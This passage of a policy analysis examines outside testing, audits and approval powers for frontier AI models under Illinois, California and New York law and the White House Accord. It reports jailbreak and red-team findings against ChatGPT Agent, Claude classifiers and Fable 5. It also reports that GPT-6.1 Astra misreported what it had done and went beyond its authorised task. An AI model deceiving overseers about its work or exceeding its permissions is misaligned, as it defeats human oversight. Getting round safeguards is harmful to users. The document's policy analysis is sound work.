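The developer therefore writes much of the standard that its auditor will apply. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's existing policies provide for outside testing "as appropriate", and OpenAI's provides for it "when available and feasible". If a company decided that outside testing of a model wasn't appropriate, an auditor would struggle to call this a violation of such a policy. The Act also fines companies for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. Still, an auditor could catch a company that skipped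 a promised test or deployed a model before completing its own review, and an outsider testing only the model would miss both.

#### Who can be the auditor

The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, so Meta couldn't hire Scale AI, which it partly owns. The Act allows ordinary fees but forbids any payment that depends on the result.

An auditor also needs demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier AI safety. An accounting firm could presumably meet this requirement by hiring a few such specialists. That would ease the shortage of evaluators, but the firm might check records well and still miss a technical weakness that METR would have spotted. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but nobody has settled what those are for frontier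 AI.

#### What the auditor sees and the public learns

The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict notes and copies.

The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. It must also describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Such a report comes close to an attestation, but the Act doesn't require a statement of confidence or a date after which readers should stop relying on the result.

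Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The Act doesn't guarantee the auditor a right to object publicly to the redactions. The state is also entitled only to a redacted copy. A later provision exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom of information requests, so lawmakers seem to have expected that officials might sometimes obtain one.

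A company that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue to enforce this. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the audit requirement covers. It would be too small to matter to the largest, and reputational damage would probably be a better deterrent.

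#### Disclosure, including to trusted partners

Illinois also requires disclosure when a developer deploys a model. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The public can't obtain these summaries through freedom of information requests.

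The Act's definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to an outsider if the main purpose is to research, develop or evaluate the model. A developer can therefore send a checkpoint to METR without publishing anything. But a bank that uses a model to find flaws in its own software isn't mainly evaluating the model, so a limited release to trusted partners, like the one Anthropic arranged for Claude Mythos Preview, would probably count as deployment. If so, the developer would have to publish its report when the partners got the model, which could be months before the public got it.

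### California and New York

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois closely followed the definitions and thresholds in California's SB 53 and the amended version of New York's RAISE Act. The California and New York laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and to disclose the role of outside evaluators when they release a model. Neither requires developers to use outside evaluators or to undergo an audit.

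| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Large developers | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Auditor qualifications | None, as there is no audit | None, as there is no audit | Competence and no financial interest |
| Publication | Framework and a report on each new model | Framework and a report on each new model | The same, plus the redacted audit |
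| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

California now requires large developers to state how far outside evaluators were involved in testing a new model, and a false statement could lead to a penalty. The duty applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It is weak by itself, but it makes it harder for developers to say nothing about outside testing.

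California has since started to regulate the evaluators. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further bills. SB 813 sets up "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a voluntary framework. The state will set requirements for these organisations' expertise, methods and independence from the companies they assess. It must certify them by 1 January 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article reproduced on McNerney's website. The second bill, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported.

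A developer in California can comply with both bills without hiring anyone. The bills may matter more in Illinois, where companies must start retaining auditors on the date California's certifications are due. Illinois doesn't require a Californian certificate, but an auditor could use one as evidence of competence. California might certify too few organisations, or set low standards to certify enough.

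### Could federal law override the states?

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state laws as an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common model. Both descriptions are fair, because a developer can write one framework and one report for all three states but needs an auditor only for Illinois.

In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he asked for draft legislation that would override many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so developers have to plan for state requirements unless Congress, a court or a valid federal regulation displaces them.

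Illinois can let developers comply with a federal rule instead of its own law if the federal rule requires equivalent audits and incident reports. Executive Order 14409 doesn't appear to qualify, because its testing process is voluntary and involves no audit. Illinois has also barred its cities from regulating frontier models, so developers don't face different rules in each city.

### The White House Accord

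On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The two-page text describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't hack other systems in unintended ways.
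2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outsider, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The third layer covers the company's controls, so it could include the monitoring of internal agents, which tests before release usually miss. But the companies could keep this promise without letting outsiders test a new model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single testing method. Each company can presumably choose its own assessor. The published terms set no deadline for the first assessment and don't require the results to be made public. OpenAI has linked its four agreements with assessors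 to the Accord, and their very different terms show how much freedom the Accord allows.

The fourth layer may be the most useful. An outside assessor who reports only to the executives responsible for a launch can't do much if they ignore a finding. A board committee can question those executives, but how much this helps depends on how independent the committee is and whether it hears from the assessor directly.

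The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Until then, a company that breaks its promise risks mainly embarrassment. A regulator might argue that a company had deceived customers by falsely claiming to follow the Accord, but terms this general would make that difficult to prove.

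### Were earlier promises kept?

Five of the six signatories, all except xAI, had made similar promises to the previous administration. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (July 2023), seven companies committed to internal and external security testing of their systems before release, carried out partly by independent experts. Eight more, including Nvidia, joined that September. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

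At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries, including xAI and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assess risks before deployment and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". They also agreed to publish safety frameworks and to explain how, if at all, outsiders were involved in assessing risks.

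Companies' promises of outside testing before release have become less definite. The 2023 text committed them to outside testing, the Seoul text let them decide when it was appropriate, and the Accord replaced it with an assessment of internal controls. The later texts improved in other ways. The Seoul text led companies to publish frameworks, which state laws now require them to follow, and the Accord added the board committee.

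The best available evidence on outside testing suggests that companies kept the 2023 promise unevenly. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) examined one recent model from each of eight companies, four of which had made the promise in July 2023. Of those four, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had disclosed outside testing and Meta had not. One model per company is a small sample, and Meta may have had outside tests it didn't disclose. The survey also assessed companies against the EU Code, not their 2023 promises, so it can't show whether Meta broke its promise.

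The 2023 promise was also easy to keep. It set no minimum time, level of access or duty to publish, so a few days of outside testing would satisfy it. Testing increased after 2023, but some of the increase would probably have happened anyway, since OpenAI was already inviting outside experts to test its models before it signed. Much of the increase is therefore hard to credit to the promise. The Accord will be even harder to check unless companies publish who assessed their controls and what they found.

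### One release in three places

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion plans to release a model in Europe, Illinois and California on 1 March 2028. The company has been a large frontier developer since 2026 and has signed the EU Code. It trained the model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The model is much better at biology than the company's earlier ones, so the company can't use the "similarly safe" exception.

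| When | Europe | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 5 January | Starts a public call for evaluators if it has none, leaving 20 business days for the call and 20 for testing | Already has a current disclosure statement on file with the state | Nothing specific to this release |
| 1 March | Sends the AI Office the full Model Report | Publishes a report that includes the role of outside evaluators | Can publish the same report |
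| By 22 March | Sends the full Model Report if the AI Office accepted a shorter one | Nothing further | Nothing further |
| Later in 2028 | Gives evaluators access to the released model | Has its first annual audit and publishes it within 30 days | No audit |

The Illinois audit can come after the release. If the auditor delivered its report on 1 November, the company could publish it as late as 1 December, nine months after customers first used the model. A careful company would choose a date in the autumn of 2027 instead of 5 January, because it also has to negotiate contracts and set up access.

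If the company skips outside testing to launch sooner, it can lawfully report in Illinois and California that no outsiders were involved, unless its own framework promised otherwise. In Europe it would break the Code. It could still argue that its internal tests satisfied the AI Act, but the Commission could run its own tests on the model and, if it found a violation of the Act, fine the company up to $60 million (3% of $2 billion). The maximum for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million.

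If outside evaluators tested the model and warned in late February that it could help someone make a biological weapon, the company would still decide whether to release it on 1 March. Under the Code, it can proceed only if it determines that the risk is acceptable, and it must tell the AI Office whether and how the evaluators' findings influenced that decision. In Illinois and California, it would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment, with redactions where the law allows.

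A company with the same model but only $100 million in revenue would avoid the Illinois audit and, in both states, the requirement to disclose the role of outside evaluators. The European duties would still apply because they depend on the model's training and capabilities, though the Code lets small companies ask the AI Office for help arranging outside tests. This is a gap in the state laws, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. The gap may stay small as long as training a frontier model costs far more than such a company can afford.

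## Can outside testers delay or stop a release?

In almost every case today, the developer decides whether to release a model, even if outsiders have warned against it. Outsiders can have four kinds of power over that decision.

| Power | Who holds it today | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| To advise | Almost every outside evaluator, including CAISI and UK AISI | Ignore the advice |
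| To publish a warning | METR at Anthropic, and UK AISI in some of its work | Release anyway, at some cost to its reputation |
| To escalate to a board or government | Transluce at OpenAI, and probably the auditors under the White House Accord | Release, unless the board or government steps in |
| To withhold approval | No outside evaluator | Nothing, until it has approval |

Most evaluators can only advise. OpenAI says outside assessments help "inform" its deployment decisions. The US government's 30-day window is also formally advisory, because officials have no right to refuse a release.

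A public warning has the most influence before launch, but most of OpenAI's testers need its written approval to publish. METR doesn't need Anthropic's approval to publish, though its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have so far come out after the main models were already in use.

Transluce could indirectly delay an OpenAI launch by persuading the company's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive Transluce's full report on OpenAI and has the authority to delay a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as a similar body for hearing serious concerns. Other companies may soon have similar arrangements. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the White House's SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

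Governments can stop a model even if they had no role in approving it. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and in June 2026 the US government used export controls to stop one.

### Flaws that outsiders found and developers fixed

ChatGPT Agent, which uses a web browser and other software on a person's behalf, came out in July 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) explains that CAISI used its early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version to look for weaknesses. It found two previously unknown flaws that, in some circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then built a demonstration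 attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

CAISI found the problem after the release, too late to delay it. Early access probably still helped, because CAISI's team already understood the design. The repair took one day, which would hardly have justified a long delay, but customers were exposed until CAISI found the problem.

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI corrected product settings, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its filters. UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, developing an attack that worked on a wide range of requests triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably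 have banned a real attacker before they finished. OpenAI doesn't say when it made each fix, so it's unclear how many were ready at launch.

VentureBeat reports that 16 researchers with PhDs relevant to biosafety made 110 attempts to get past ChatGPT Agent's safeguards. Sixteen of the attempts exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and the company's engineers used the findings to make fixes before launch.

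Anthropic reports similar results in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Both institutes tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that block attempts to get round a model's safeguards, before Anthropic deployed models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found flaws before and after deployment. Anthropic patched some individually, but one attack worked so broadly that the company redesigned the underlying system.

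These accounts come mostly from the developers, who have an interest in presenting the cooperation as a success, but the fixes are specific enough to be credible, and they show that outside testing can change what a company releases. None of the accounts includes a postponed launch. A company might have delayed a launch without announcing it, or allowed time for fixes in its original schedule.

### A release that OpenAI's own tests stopped

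OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company's own tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests the model misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking.

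Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permissions while letting it work past obstacles. OpenAI plans to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model, so it may still release a later version.

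Sam Altman had called for slower AI development earlier that month, and OpenAI signed the White House Accord the next day. Public pressure or the coming agreement may have made the company more cautious. However, the reports attribute the decision to internal tests, and there is no public evidence that an outside evaluator asked for it.

OpenAI's safety staff have advantages over outsiders, including continuous access and direct contact with the people who set the launch date. But OpenAI can overrule them, and this decision does not oblige it to hold back the next model that gets similar results.

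### Who suspended Claude Fable 5?

The US Commerce Department imposed the restrictions that took Fable 5 offline on 12 June 2026, three days after its release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter imposing them. The restrictions required Anthropic to get government approval before offering Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

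Outsiders had a part in this, but not as official testers. In the weeks before launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent a combined thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that none of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that bypasses the safeguards for a wide range of tasks. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government had known about the launch and not objected.

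Amazon's researchers found a narrower jailbreak after the release, and *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about it. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. On 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, and the Commerce Department's letter followed that evening.

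Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was a launch partner for its Project Glasswing, but it had no power to suspend Fable 5. It is unclear whether Jassy expected the government would.

Amazon's report triggered the decision but was probably not the only reason for it. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked that access without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan also relay a report that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic and the administration had already fallen out over military use of the company's models.

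People still disagree about how dangerous Amazon's finding was. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Officials maintained that the bypass gave users dangerous capabilities, and a source familiar with their thinking said Anthropic had dismissed the problem instead of fixing it or pausing access.

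Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the 18-day controls ended on 30 June. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. There is therefore published evidence that CAISI had a role in the model's return, but none that it had a role in the suspension.

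NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The government had exercised a power of approval over at least this model, although no law on AI testing gave it one.

### Medicines and aircraft

Outside testers of AI models usually have to find a danger in the time the developer gives them, and if they run out of time, the launch goes ahead. In the United States, by contrast, a company can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and an airline can't fly passengers in a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. In both cases the manufacturer has to supply the evidence, and missing evidence delays the product.

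Requiring approval would reverse that incentive, because a developer that gave testers three days, or withheld a version they needed, would delay its own launch. This is probably the best argument for requiring approval, since it would help with many of the problems of short and shallow access.

The analogy with medicines is weaker when it comes to use, because the FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, while people use the same AI model to write software, plan holidays and study viruses. But doctors can also prescribe a drug for conditions the FDA never considered, so its approval does not cover every use. An AI regulator could likewise limit its assessment to a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and state that it had not judged other risks.

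AI models also change much more often than medicines or aircraft. A medicine's active ingredient stays the same for years, and aircraft manufacturers need approval for major design changes, but a developer can change a model's filters, instructions or tools in an afternoon. If every change required a new review, safety repairs like the one to Fable 5 would have to wait for approval. A regulator could review only substantial changes, but developers might then divide a large change into several small ones.

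The lack of settled standards is a more serious difficulty. Drug trials usually measure an outcome that researchers chose in advance. Aircraft designers must make catastrophic failures extremely improbable, which is commonly interpreted as about one per billion flight hours. AI has no comparable standards, and Anthropic and the government drew opposite conclusions from Amazon's report. Without agreed standards, officials with the power to approve releases would rely heavily on their own discretion.

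Anthropic is drafting a partial standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find or obtain it?

Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first question, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things. All these companies have an interest in making intervention rare, so a regulator should check their scale before adopting it.

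Aviation also shows how approval can fail. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, then certified the aircraft, whose flight control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. An AI regulator that relied on developers' tests could make a similar mistake.

Another difference is that a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Advance approval is therefore less necessary for these models than for open-weight ones, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. Approval before public release also wouldn't cover internal use, where the attack on Hugging Face began.

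### Proposals for a power to block

Several proposals in Congress would let the government block a model. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act, the FRONTIER Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* covers a fourth, the American AI Security Act, introduced in November. Anthropic has written its own proposal, which the law firm Baker Botts summarises in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

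| Proposal | Who could stop a release | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The developer needs approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act and draft SAFE AI Act | The government, through a similar regulator | The government can block dangerous models |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, under Commerce Department rules | The developer must generally follow the NSA's recommendations |
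| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The model could foreseeably and soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people |

Anthropic's bill would also require outside evaluators to notify the Commerce Department within 72 hours of any imminent risk of a kind the bill covers.

Proposals of this kind have not yet become law (Tam, *United States*). A Senate draft bill in September would have let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would leave stronger state laws in place. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*) think it is still unclear what Congress will do about AI.

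### What would a 30-day delay cost?

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into an index of AI capabilities. From February 2024 to June 2026, models that led this index kept the lead for a median of seven weeks. A 30-day review would last about 60% as long, and a 60-day review would last longer than the median lead. The FDA usually aims to review a new drug in about ten months, or six times the median lead.

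These comparisons help explain why developers dislike delay, but they don't measure how much delay harms society. If only one company had to wait, many of its customers would use a rival's slightly weaker model, so much of its lost revenue would go to that rival. If every leading company waited 30 days, each new model would arrive 30 days later but would still lead for about as long as before.

The cost to society is the benefit people lose by using the best existing model instead of the new one during the delay. Against that, a regulator would have to set the harm that the review prevents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model would be worth $20 million a day more to its users than the best alternative, and that a serious incident would cost $10 billion:

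| Extra delay | Lost benefit | Fall in the chance of an incident needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | $200 million | 2 percentage points |
| 30 days | $600 million | 6 percentage points |
| 60 days | $1.2 billion | 12 percentage points |

A 30-day review adds 10 days if it runs alongside 20 days of tests the developer would have run anyway. Starting the review early could therefore save more time than shortening it. Delaying a model that finds software flaws also delays the repairs defenders would make with it. Nobody has reliable figures for the added delay, the benefits lost or the reduction in risk, and the reduction in risk is the hardest to estimate.

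Taking a model offline after release is probably more disruptive per day than delaying its release. Fable 5's users had almost no warning before it went offline. Customers can at least plan around the date of a scheduled review.

### Objections and replies

One objection to requiring approval is that it would protect the largest companies, which can spread the cost of a review over more sales. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve its own interests. Anthropic's policy framework would apply only to companies that develop very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. This exempts start-ups, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. A threshold based on capability would cover that company, but someone would have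 to test its model first to find out whether the threshold applied.

The suspension of Fable 5 shows why people worry about state control. Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration, had 90 minutes to comply and received a letter that gave no specific details of the security concern. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". But this happened without a licensing law, and one that required published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal could restrain officials more than the present arrangement does.

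Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models through a transparent statutory process. Its draft bill would restrain officials the most, because they would have to convince a judge. The bill would also make a suspension like Fable 5's much harder, so Anthropic has an obvious interest in the design. A judge may struggle to assess a near-term risk of 50 deaths from a model that few people have used.

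Fixed deadlines would stop officials from blocking a model by doing nothing. The American AI Security Act allows 30 days for a review, with a possible 30-day extension, and lets the developer release the model if the government doesn't finish in time. But an overworked agency could miss the deadline and let a harmful model through. A safer rule would allow only a limited release after a missed deadline, followed by wider release unless reviewers find a serious problem.

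Blocking an American model for helping with an attack achieves little if anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Kimi K2.7, and get the same help. Regulators should therefore consider what a new model adds to the tools already available. Under that test, regulators would block fewer models as open-weight models improve, but the test would not stop a foreign developer from publishing the weights of a more dangerous model.

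Many critics also fear losing ground to China. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Fortune that anything that stops the development of technology would leave the United States behind. However, during a 30-day wait before public release, a company can still use the model internally and train the next one. It mainly loses sales and some customer feedback, so its technical lead should shrink by much less than 30 days.

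Staged release would further reduce the disruption from a delay, because trusted partners could use the model while reviewers finished their work. OpenAI accepted a government request to begin GPT-5.6's release this way, but said such oversight "should not become the long-term default". The stages can protect the public only if reviewers have the power to hold back the next one. Under the voluntary American process, the developer still makes that decision, unless the government uses export controls again.
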